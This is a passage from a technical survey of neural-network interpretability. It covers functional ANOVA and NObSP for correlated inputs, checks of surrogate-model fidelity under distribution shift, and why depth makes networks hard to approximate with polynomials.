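The decomposition is unique only if the inputs are not too closely related. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires that, however the inputs are split into two groups, their joint density is at least some fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded box and that their density stays above some positive number throughout it. Both conditions exclude data in which some combinations of input values never occur.

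These conditions are stricter than necessary. Correlated normal inputs violate both, yet the decomposition of x1·x2 above is unique for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. If x1 and x2 in the example network are normal and almost equal, the generalised decomposition gives nearly the same curves as ALE. When they are exactly equal, the decomposition is not unique, because we can add any function of x1 to one main effect and subtract the same function of x2 from the other without changing their sum.

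### Importance scores for correlated inputs

First-order and total indices still measure reductions in variance when inputs are correlated, as Hahn and colleagues explain, but they can be harder to interpret. If x1 = x2, either input determines the output, so both first-order indices are 1. Learning the other input then adds nothing, so both total indices are 0. With independent inputs, a total index of 0 meant that the network ignored the input, but here it only means that the input is redundant.

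If we redraw each input independently of the others when estimating its total index, an index of zero again means that the input has no effect on the output. In the example, this gives 0.5 for x1 and 1.23 for x2. These values can't be shares of the variance, since one of them exceeds 1. Computing them also requires querying unrealistic combinations of inputs, as partial dependence does.

Zhu and Apley argue that importance scores should not have to add up to the output's variance. For example, if the output is x1 + x2 and the inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, the output's variance is 0.2, and dividing it equally gives each input a score of 0.1. Such low scores would be misleading if someone could later change the inputs separately, but they are fair if the inputs will always offset each other, and Zhu and Apley accept that the choice depends on the application. They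 propose accumulating local effects along many paths through the data and using the variance of the resulting curves as the score. In their tests, the rankings resembled those from Shapley values when correlations were mild and were more reliable when correlations were strong.

Another option is to split each input's share of the variance into a correlated and an uncorrelated part and report both. *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, 2011) describes a method by Xu and Gertner that does this, originally only for linear models. An input that matters only through its correlation with others, like height in the medical example, has no uncorrelated part.

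We can also change the inputs so that we don't have to divide the credit between correlated ones. Hahn and colleagues add a layer to the front of a trained network that converts uncorrelated combinations of inputs back into the original inputs. The network's function stays the same, so it needs no retraining. When x1 = x2, only the combination x1 + x2 varies, and it receives all the credit. This is less specific than a score for each input, but it doesn't go beyond what the data support.

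### NObSP: one input at a time

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, use the network's own hidden units to build a curve for each input. This relies on the output being a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. Their method finds the part of the output that belongs to input k as follows:

1. Standardise the inputs, so that 0 is the average of each.
2. Run the network on all N cases with every input except k set to 0, and record the activations of the last hidden layer in a matrix A, with one row per case and one column per unit.
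3. Run it again with only input k set to 0, and record the activations in a matrix B.
4. Subtract the mean from each column of A and B.
5. Project the network's outputs onto the columns of A along the columns of B.

An ordinary projection would find the combination of A's columns closest to the output, so it would also credit input k with effects that other inputs could explain. The projection in step 5 is oblique: it maps anything that we can build from the columns of B to zero. In the linear example with both βs equal to 1 and ρ = 0.5, the ordinary projection onto x1 is 1.5·x1, and the oblique projection along x2 is x1. The projector is

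P = A·(Aᵀ·Q·A)†·Aᵀ·Q, with Q = I − B·(Bᵀ·B)†·Bᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and † marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. Multiplying by Q removes everything that the columns of B can explain.

P has N rows and N columns, or 16 million entries for 4,000 cases. Caicedo and colleagues use two regressions to avoid computing it. They first regress the outputs and each column of A on the columns of B and keep the residuals. Then they regress the output residuals on the residuals of A, which gives one coefficient per hidden unit. Multiplying A by these coefficients gives the same result as applying P, apart from a small penalty that stabilises the regressions. We find the contribution of input k in a new case by running the network with the other inputs at 0 and applying the stored coefficients. The remainder is the part of the output that the inputs'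 curves don't explain, and Caicedo and colleagues interpret it as interactions.

In the example network, setting x2 to 0 gives both hidden units the activation ReLU(x1), and setting x1 to 0 gives them the activations ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). When the inputs are independent and normal, the regression assigns x1 a contribution of 0 and x2 a contribution of ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) = x2. Functional ANOVA assigns the same contributions.

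The method fails when x1 = x2. The output, 2·ReLU(x2), then also equals 2·ReLU(x1), so the regression for each input removes all of it as an effect of the other input before fitting anything. The method therefore attributes none of the output to either input and leaves all of it in the remainder, even though a function of a single input would describe it perfectly. If the inputs are normal and almost equal, the same calculation gives about 0.5·ReLU(x1) and 1.5·ReLU(x2), relying on the tiny differences between them.

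Caicedo and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique if no nonzero combination of A's columns is also a combination of B's, a condition that rules out this case. Otherwise, they say, the software uses the solution with the smallest coefficients, which is unique but may not divide the credit sensibly.

### What the experiments test

Caicedo and colleagues tested the method on data from a known formula,

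y = |x1| + x2³ + e^x3 + sin(2·x4) + 0·x5

plus a little noise. They generated 1,000 cases, kept 200 for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They compared NObSP with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

| Measure | NObSP | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
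|---|---|---|---|
| R² with the true components | 0.989 | 0.966 | 0.922 |
| Average size of the contribution of x5, which has no effect | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| R² of the summed contributions with the network's output | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

NObSP recovered all four components best, with the largest advantages on the cubic and the sine. But the formula has no interactions, which suits NObSP because it extracts single-input curves and leaves everything else in a remainder. If the network had learned the formula exactly, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients would also have recovered the components, apart from numerical error. Trained networks usually learn some spurious interactions, which these two methods divide among the inputs and NObSP leaves out of its curves. NObSP's curves are therefore closer to the true formula, but their sum matches the network's output less closely, which is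 why its reconstruction R² is 0.975.

A benchmark with real interactions and strongly correlated inputs would better test the paper's main claim. The description of the current benchmark doesn't mention correlation. The experiment also omits partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), which would be more natural comparisons because both produce curves and recover additive functions.

For real data, where the true components are unknown, Caicedo and colleagues used two other measures. Faithfulness is the rank correlation between each input's average contribution and the change in the prediction when that input is set to its baseline. The pair test takes pairs of real cases that differ mainly in one input and correlates the difference in the network's output with the difference in that input's contribution. In the table, IG stands for Integrated Gradients and KS for KernelSHAP.

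| Data set | Faithfulness: NObSP | IG | KS | Pair test: NObSP | IG | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.484 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.922 | 0.434 | 0.401 | 0.396 |
| Wine | 0.916 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.254 | 0.228 | 0.275 |
| Adult | 0.861 | 0.986 | 0.819 | 0.629 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| German Credit | 0.764 | 0.962 | 0.756 | 0.204 | 0.216 | 0.259 |
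| Bank Marketing | 0.847 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.417 | 0.434 | 0.522 |
| Covertype | 0.853 | 0.954 | 0.871 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.384 |
| Diabetes | 0.912 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 0.519 | 0.630 | 0.658 |
| California Housing | 0.878 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.668 | 0.600 | 0.745 |

Integrated Gradients had the highest faithfulness on every data set except Iris, where all three methods tied. Iris has only four inputs, so a perfect ranking is not very impressive. The faithfulness measure favours Integrated Gradients because both compare each input with a baseline, and the measure itself relies on unrealistic inputs. The pair test is more relevant to correlated data because it compares real cases. NObSP did best on that test for two of the nine data sets, Iris and Breast Cancer. Caicedo and colleagues caution that the pair test is not a standard measure and don't treat its results as evidence that any method is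 superior. KernelSHAP may also have an advantage on the test because its contributions include shares of the interactions.

### Are the isolated inputs realistic?

NObSP can still rely on unlikely combinations of inputs, although Caicedo and colleagues say it avoids partial dependence's extrapolation into them. It never averages the network's output over such combinations, and it fits the final curves to outputs on real cases, but the activations in A and B come from altered inputs. If height and weight are strongly correlated, a very tall person of average weight is already unusual, and A contains activations for such a person with every other input at its average too.

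These activations determine which curves the method can fit. In the example, when x1 and x2 are almost equal, the best curve for x1 is close to ½·|x1|, but the isolated runs produce only multiples of ReLU(x1). The NObSP curve for x1 is therefore flat below zero, where the ALE curve slopes downward.

Categorical inputs make the problem worse. The Adult census data have 124 inputs after Caicedo and colleagues convert each category, such as an occupation, into a separate column of zeros and ones. Setting all the occupation columns to 0 describes a person with no occupation category, not even "unknown". Setting them to their averages would describe a person who belongs partly to every category. If every category has its own column, the columns for each question also add up to 1, so any one column can be calculated from the others. This is the same kind of redundancy as x1 = x2. The redundancy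 may help explain why NObSP trailed furthest behind KernelSHAP on Adult in the pair test, though interactions could also be responsible.

The paper's list of limitations includes the choice of baseline, the need for a set of cases to fit the coefficients, and the assumption that the last layer is linear. Computing interactions also requires a separate calculation for every pair of inputs, or 7,626 for Adult. The list omits correlated inputs whose effects the method cannot separate. It does include the difficulty of interpreting the size of the remainder in early experiments. This difficulty is unsurprising because the remainder can contain interactions, effects that several inputs could explain equally well, and curves that the isolated activations cannot reproduce.

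## Checking whether the approximation can be trusted

The coefficients, curves and variance shares in the previous sections describe the approximation, so they apply to the network only as far as the two functions agree. A single R² is weak evidence of that agreement. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding, and each can catch a failure that the earlier ones miss.

### Error against the network

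The first check is to compare the approximation's output with the network's own, because accuracy on the true labels doesn't measure how closely the two match. In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, the imitation of LeNet classifies 89.80% of the FashionMNIST test images correctly and LeNet itself 89.16%, yet the two disagree on 7% of the images.

Testing an approximation against the true labels can also make a good one look bad. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear function to its predictions. The linear function had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network itself scored 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear regression fitted directly to them scored 0.78. Eshbaugh rightly concludes that explaining a network is not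 the same as explaining the data.

The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is puzzlingly large, though. If both linear functions were exact least-squares fits to the same cases, the gap would be the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The network's whole error is only 0.13 of the variance, so a linear correction would remove most of it. Differences between training and test cases, or an imprecise fit, probably explain some of the gap.

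### Fresh inputs from the real distribution

An approximation with many coefficients can match the network on the inputs used to fit it and fail on others. A quadratic in 784 pixels has enough coefficients to reproduce the network's scores on all 60,000 MNIST training images, so a low FVU on those images is not evidence that it matches the network on other images.

Testing on fresh inputs from an assumed distribution can also understate the error on real inputs. For the example network with normal inputs, the best quadratic is x2 + 0.564·x1·x2, with an FVU of 0.033. If the real inputs are instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the network equals x2 + x1·x2, so the approximant is off by 0.436 on every input and its FVU is 0.095, almost three times the expected figure. The R² of over 95% that Belrose and Rigg report is also for inputs from an assumed distribution, a mixture that imitates the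 digits. Running the network and its approximant on the real test images would show how much the R² changes.

### Decisions and probabilities

In a classifier, a small error in the scores can reverse a close decision, while a large error can leave a clear one unchanged. We therefore count how often the two functions choose the same class and also measure how far apart their probabilities are. With p for the network's probabilities and q for the approximant's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

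Σ p·ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the first a probability of 0.99, while the approximant gives it 0.51. They choose the same class, but the divergence is 0.62. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the choices differ but the divergence is only 0.0008. This is how the third-degree polynomials on Covertype could agree with the network on 95% of patches despite much larger errors in the scores.

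The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows without limit as q approaches zero for a class to which the network assigns a nonzero probability, so a few inputs can dominate its average. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, ½·Σ(√p − √q)², which never exceeds 1. It is 0.22 in the first case above and 0.0002 in the second.

### Repeating the fit and the training

Refitting the approximation on new samples shows which coefficients we can interpret. In the example, the coefficient of x1·x2 varies around 0.564, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 when each sample has 100 normally distributed inputs and about 0.005 when it has 10,000. Since the network's outputs contain no noise, this variation comes entirely from the part of the function that the quadratic cannot reproduce.

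Retraining the network tests whether conclusions drawn from one network also hold for the data. If the coefficients change from one training run to the next, as they did for the four softplus networks of Morala and colleagues, those conclusions don't carry over to the data, though each approximant may still describe its own network correctly. To find out whether the networks compute different functions, we can run them on the same inputs and compute the FVU of one against another. If the networks agree closely but their coefficients do not, the fit is causing the difference, most often because some of the inputs are nearly redundant.

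### A planted irrelevant input

Even an irrelevant input gets a fitted coefficient slightly different from zero, so we need to know how large such a coefficient can be. We can estimate this by adding a column of random numbers, x3, to the fit but not to the network's inputs. In a linear fit to the example network with 100 samples, the coefficient of x3 has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so we should ignore other coefficients of that size.

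This check catches inputs that the approximation wrongly marks as important, but not important inputs that it misses. In the linear fit, the coefficient of x1 is as small as that of x3, so we would wrongly dismiss x1 along with x3. In the quadratic fit, the coefficient of x1·x2 is far larger than any that involves x3, so we would no longer dismiss x1.

We can also add the input before training, as Caicedo and colleagues did with x5 in their benchmark of known components. The network may then learn to use it by accident, so a nonzero coefficient could be correct, and we have to query the network to find out.

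### Removing inputs from the network itself

If the approximant is right about which inputs matter, changing those inputs should change the network's output, and changing the others should not. In the example, the linear approximant ignores x1, but setting x1 to 0 in the network changes the output by 27% of its variance on average, so the approximant has missed an input that matters.

Belrose and Rigg tested only the first half when they removed ten directions from the digit images. When inputs are correlated, it helps to replace a value with one from a similar case, because a fixed value such as 0 can produce inputs unlike any real one. Caicedo and colleagues warn that every measure of this kind favors some methods over others, and they report several.

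Recent work on language models suggests that models agree more on their outputs than on how the inputs affect those outputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when studying an open model can explain a closed one. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of each answer, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes. On these questions, every pair agreed less about the effects of sentences than about the answers.

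Some of this gap reflects how easy it is to agree on answers. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the log-odds was 0.66 overall but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. The gap reversed when both models answered correctly. A high R² may come mostly from differences between classes, so computing it within each class too is a useful check. This applies to any classifier, although the example here uses large models to approximate one another rather than simple functions fitted to a network.

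### Moving the inputs

All the checks so far use inputs like those in the data. A shift test changes the input distribution and keeps the approximant fixed. If the mean of x1 in the example network moves from 0 to 5, with its variance unchanged and x2 still standard normal, both hidden units are active on nearly every input, and the output is almost exactly 2·x2, with a variance of 4.

The linear approximant, x2, is off by x2, so its mean squared error is 1 and its FVU is 0.25. The quadratic is off by x2·(1 − 0.564·x1), which gives

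MSE = E[(1 − 0.564·x1)²] = 1 − 5.64 + 0.318·26 ≈ 3.63

and an FVU of 0.91. The table shows the FVU of both approximants as the mean moves.

| Mean of x1 | Linear approximant | Quadratic approximant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.909 |

The quadratic approximates the network much better than the linear approximant does near the data, but much worse far from it. Its slope in x2 is 1 + 0.564·x1, which keeps growing with x1 and reaches 3.8 at x1 = 5, while the network's slope levels off at 2. The linear approximant's slope of 1 is also wrong, but its error does not keep growing. The FVU at a mean of 0 does not show that a better fit near the data can extrapolate worse.

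FVU can also be high after a shift even when a simple function would fit the network well. At a mean of 5, refitting gives 2·x2 with almost no error, which is simpler than either of the old descriptions.

### Simplified models on new data

The same thing happens with real data. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) used three data sets, each covering two places: 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. They built simplified models of a five-layer network from the data for one place and tested them on the other. LIME and SHAP produced sets of linear models, each for use near one typical case, and MUSE produced a set of if-then rules.

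Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, ROPE, minimises the largest error that small shifts in a few inputs can cause. The table shows how often each simplified model matched the network's prediction, first in the original place and then in the new one.

| Simplified model | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
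| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The predictions have two possible values, so a coin toss would agree with the network half the time. In the new school district, MUSE agreed with it barely more often than that. The single logistic regression's agreement hardly fell there, but it was already low in the original district. ROPE's rule sets are more convincing because they agreed with the network most often in both districts.

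Robustness to shifts should also improve the account of how individual inputs affect the output. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case error over the allowed shifts is at most ε, then when one input moves by an allowed amount, the resulting changes in the approximant's output and the network's output differ by at most 2ε on average. The proof adds the error before the move to the error after it. Ordinary fidelity covers only the starting points, so it gives no such guarantee.

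In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified part of a network instead of the whole function. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. An attention layer compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which positions exchange information. The researchers reduced the second layer's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to as few as four, keeping the directions along which these vectors varied most on the training data.

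The four-dimensional version made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar patterns of nesting. On unfamiliar patterns, it deviated considerably while the original remained almost perfect, so someone who relied on it would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which made each position attend only to its best match, slightly outperformed the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, so someone who relied on that one would have overestimated the network.

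Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention component, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap. They suggest that the simplification can drop a feature because it varies too little in the training data, even though the feature is essential on other data.

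Eshbaugh also ran a shift test on a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. He trained the network on house values in middle-income areas of California, fitted a linear function to it, and tested the network and the linear function on the poorest and richest areas. The table shows root mean squared errors against the true values.

| Areas | R² of linear function against network | Network's error | Linear function's error |
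|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the poorest areas, the linear function no longer described the network well. Eshbaugh attributes this to strong nonlinearity there. The network's outputs may also vary less among poor areas, which would lower the R² even if the function and the network disagreed by the same absolute amount. In the richest areas, the linear function described the network as well as before, but the network had become unreliable. Testing the linear function against the network on shifted data therefore can't replace testing against the true outcomes.

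### What a high average can hide

The quadratic approximant in the example explains 96.7% of the variance when the inputs are standard normal, but it misses perhaps the most striking fact about the network: the output is exactly zero whenever x1 is below −|x2|, which covers a quarter of all inputs. In that region the quadratic is zero only where x2 = 0 or x1 = −1.77. At (−3, 1) it gives −0.69.

The quadratic also gets the direction of x2's effect wrong when x1 is below −1.77, which happens on about 4% of inputs. On those inputs, raising x2 lowers the quadratic's output, but it never lowers the network's. If the output were a drug dose, the region where the network gives a dose of zero could matter more than the other 96% of the variance.

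The quadratic's typical error in the zero region is 0.21, the same as in the other three wedges, so computing the error separately for each region would not reveal the problem. Plotting the network's outputs next to the approximant's would reveal it, because a quarter of the points would lie on a flat line. The exact linear pieces show the zero region immediately.

### Two networks with the same function

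Suppose that an approximant passes every check and equals the network on every possible input. We would still not know how the network computes its output. Consider a second network:

2·x2 + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) for every z, this is the same function as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). (In a strictly fully connected network, two more units would supply the 2·x2 term as 2·ReLU(x2) − 2·ReLU(−x2).) But each of the two ReLUs shown is active exactly where its counterpart in the first network is inactive. At (−2, 1), the first network outputs 0 because both its units are off, while the second computes 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

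The two networks have identical approximants, Sobol indices and local slopes. They can be distinguished by intervening on their hidden units, but not by any experiment on their inputs. At (1, 1), switching off the unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) reduces the first network's output from 2 to 0, while switching off the unit that computes ReLU(−x1 − x2) in the second network changes nothing. This difference matters to anyone who wants to prune the network or edit its weights.

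Studying the hidden units does not always produce a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. They tested every circuit, a subset of the units and connections that can run on its own. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all their test inputs. On average, the units of each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways.

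Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so harder tasks may allow fewer interpretations. The circuits only had to give the right answer, not reproduce the network's numerical output, and a stricter test would probably admit fewer circuits. Even so, these results undermine the assumption that a network has one true mechanism that current methods can find.

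### When the function is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to serve its purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour. For some purposes, describing the inputs and outputs is enough. Suppose a lender is not allowed to use an applicant's sex. If changing only that input changes the network's output, the network relies on it and breaks the rule, whatever its hidden units do. The same is true of any other network that computes the same function.

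The approximant can help identify which inputs to check, but the proof has to come from testing the network itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example in which x1 and x2 are always equal, the network's prediction depends on whether x2 is positive or zero, and the explanation refers only to x1. The explanation agrees with the network on every case in the data. If x2 is a forbidden input, the explanation would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use it. Changing x2 while keeping x1 fixed reveals that it does. This test uses unrealistic inputs, which was an objection to partial dependence, but they are appropriate here because the question is what the network does when only the forbidden input changes.

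If changing only the forbidden input changes the output even once, the network relies on that input, but some doubt remains even if many such changes leave the output the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points, equality over plausible inputs, and exact equality over the whole input space. To show that the network never relies on the forbidden input, we need a guarantee that covers every input it could receive. The simplest guarantee is that every first-layer weight on the forbidden input is zero.

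Even that doesn't rule out indirect use, because a permitted input such as a postcode can be a proxy for a forbidden one. To detect this, we can compare the network's average output between groups of real applicants. The conditional averages from the previous section make the same comparison. They often show an effect for inputs that the network never uses, which is an advantage here.

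## Why depth makes the description harder

The example network and the digit classifier that Belrose and Rigg approximated well with a quadratic both have one hidden layer. For some specially constructed networks with more layers, researchers have proved that no low-degree polynomial is a close approximation. Trained networks are usually much simpler than these constructions, but the evidence comes mostly from measurements, many of them on small networks.

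### Degree multiplies from layer to layer

Suppose every activation function is a cubic polynomial. Adding units to a layer adds more cubics to a sum, which is still a cubic, but adding a second layer puts cubics inside a cubic, which gives degree 9. Telgarsky (2016) notes in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that adding polynomials never gives a degree above the highest among them, while composing them multiplies their degrees.

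After four hidden layers, the degree can reach 3⁴ = 81. With five inputs, raising the degree from 3 to 81 increases the number of terms in the polynomial from 56 to about 35 million, which is why NN2Poly needs its degree cap.

Algebraically, multiplying the degrees gives an upper limit on the overall degree, but it doesn't determine how large the high-degree coefficients are. Morala and colleagues found these coefficients close to zero in their networks, but this is an observation rather than a theorem.

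### A network that folds its input

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, constructed a network whose high-degree part is not small. Each layer computes the tent map

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now feed the output into a second copy. While x goes from 0 to ½, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1 and produces a complete tent. It produces another as x goes from ½ to 1. Each further layer doubles the number of tents, so k layers give 2^(k−1) tents. Each tent crosses the level ½ twice, which makes 2^k crossings.

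A network with ten of these layers has 20 hidden units and 61 weights and biases, and its output crosses ½ 1,024 times. (Telgarsky counts 2k layers because he puts an extra ReLU around each tent, but it does nothing for inputs between 0 and 1.) A polynomial of degree d can cross a given level at most d times, so it needs a degree of at least 1,024 to cross ½ that often. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units, because m units give at most m + 1 straight pieces when there is a single input.

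Matching the network approximately is hardly easier than matching it exactly. The ten-layer network's output alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,024 evenly spaced points. A polynomial of degree 100 can cross ½ at most 100 times, so it stays on one side of ½ for long stretches and must be on the wrong side at at least 45% of the points.

The table shows the R² of the best polynomials when x is uniform between 0 and 1.

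| Hidden layers | Crossings of ½ | Best line | Best quadratic | Best quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.696 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

The quadratic's R² is exactly 15/16^k. The R² of a polynomial of any fixed degree tends to zero as k grows, because the polynomial barely changes across one narrow tent while the network's output covers its whole range.

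The cosine wave ½ − (4/π²)·cos(2^k·π·x) fits much better, with an R² of 0.986 at every depth, and Telgarsky describes the repeated tents as approximate sinusoids. As with modular addition, the length of the description depends on the basis functions used.

Telgarsky's 2016 paper extends the result to approximation by any shallower network. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average absolute error of 1/64. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the theorem does not show that practical tasks have this structure or that training would find the compact deep network.

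An exponential gap between shallower and deeper networks doesn't require functions as steep as the repeated tent, whose slope is 2^k. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves such a gap between one and two hidden layers using functions whose steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

A function that shallow networks can't approximate may still be easy to describe. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for a certain input distribution, networks with one hidden layer are poor at approximating a function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. A person can describe that function in one line by comparing x1² + … + xd² with a threshold.

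### How errors grow on the way to the output

An error in one unit's output changes each potential in the next layer by the error times the connecting weight. The activation function then multiplies that change by its slope. In the tent network, the error doubles at each layer, so ten layers multiply it by 1,024. An input of 0.3 gives 0.8 after ten layers, while 0.3001 gives 0.698, so a difference of 0.0001 has grown to 0.102.

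Other networks do not amplify errors. In the constrained tanh networks of Morala and colleagues, the absolute weights into each unit add up to 1 and the slope of tanh is at most 1, so an error cannot grow from layer to layer. Each layer's cubic adds an error of at most 0.095, so the total after L hidden layers is at most 0.095·L. This limit applies before the polynomial's degree is capped. For the earlier chain of three tanh units with an input of 1, the true output is 0.566. Composing the cubics in full gives a close value of 0.507, while the capped polynomial gave 0.

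The cap does this damage without changing the coefficients it keeps. Multiplication in later layers never lowers a term's degree, so a term above the cap could not have contributed to the coefficient of a term below it. Capping at every layer therefore gives the same result as composing all the layers and deleting the high-degree terms at the end. The best low-degree fit has different coefficients, because they adjust to make up for the missing terms.

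Replacing the Taylor polynomials with least-squares fits to each layer doesn't solve the problem. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, so is t(x), which means that every layer of the tent network has the same best quadratic,

q(x) = 0.8125 − 0.9375·(2x − 1)²

with an R² of 0.938. The table compares four approximations of the two-layer network.

| Approximation | Degree | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Best quadratic for each layer, composed | 4 | 0.48 |
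| Best quartic for the whole network | 4 | 0.30 |
| Best quadratic for each layer, composed, with the fourth-degree term in 2x − 1 deleted | 2 | 12.8 |
| Best quadratic for the whole network | 2 | 0.94 |

The deleted version is a far worse approximation than a constant. The full composition does better, but its second quadratic was fitted to the exact outputs of the first layer and now receives approximate ones, some of them below 0. The error grows rapidly with more layers. At x = 0, every layer of the real network outputs 0, while the composed quadratics give −0.125, −0.65, −4.2 and −81 after one, two, three and four layers.

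Fitting the approximation to sampled outputs of the whole network avoids this accumulation at any depth. The fit still fails if the basis is wrong for the function, but the failure is visible in the measured error, here an FVU of 0.94.

### Parity

Parity is also hard for polynomials to approximate, because all its inputs act together rather than because it oscillates as tents do. For n inputs that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the parity is the product x1·x2·…·xn, which is 1 if an even number of inputs are −1. Averaging over any one input gives zero, whatever the others are, so every main effect and every interaction among fewer than n inputs is zero. The best polynomial of any degree below n is therefore the constant 0, although a single Walsh function describes parity exactly.

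A deep network can build it from pairs. For two such inputs,

x1·x2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1

and the next layer can multiply these products in pairs by the same formula. Eight inputs take three hidden layers and 1,024 inputs take ten, so the order of the interaction doubles with each layer.

However, a ReLU network can compute parity on these inputs with just one hidden layer. Parity depends only on the sum x1 + … + xn, which takes n + 1 values, and about n ReLU units can form a zigzag function of the sum that gives the correct parity at each value. Telgarsky credits Håstad (1986) with showing that shallow circuits need exponential size to compute parity, but that result applies to circuits of "and" and "or" gates. For ReLU networks, parity mainly shows that a small network of any depth can compute a function that consists entirely of a high-order interaction.

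Suppose a network has 20 inputs, and flipping any one of them always flips the output. A search through all 1,350 Walsh functions of one, two or three inputs would find only sampling noise, because the output depends on all 20 inputs together. Each input has a total index of 1 and a first-order index of 0. A few hundred queries are enough to learn that every input matters and that none acts alone, but not to find the formula.

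### How complicated trained networks are

Depth makes complicated functions possible but does not guarantee them. If we halve the output weights of every tent, each layer computes the smaller of x and 1 − x. The result lies between 0 and ½, so the next layer returns it unchanged, and ten layers compute the same two-piece function as one. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) describes a similar map whose repeated composition behaves in many different ways as a single parameter varies.

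Researchers often measure the complexity of a ReLU network by its number of linear regions. The maximum number grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, according to *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025). But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in networks with random weights, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the total number of units. For a network of 20 units, that average is on the order of 20 regions, compared with 1,024 for the tent network.

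*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) bounds the expected number of regions before training. No comparable theorem covers trained networks, but the paper argues from its theory that their region counts should stay far below exponential. In its experiments, the bound roughly holds throughout training, even on tasks that require memorisation. Those tasks are a demanding test because fitting arbitrary labels could push a network to create more regions.

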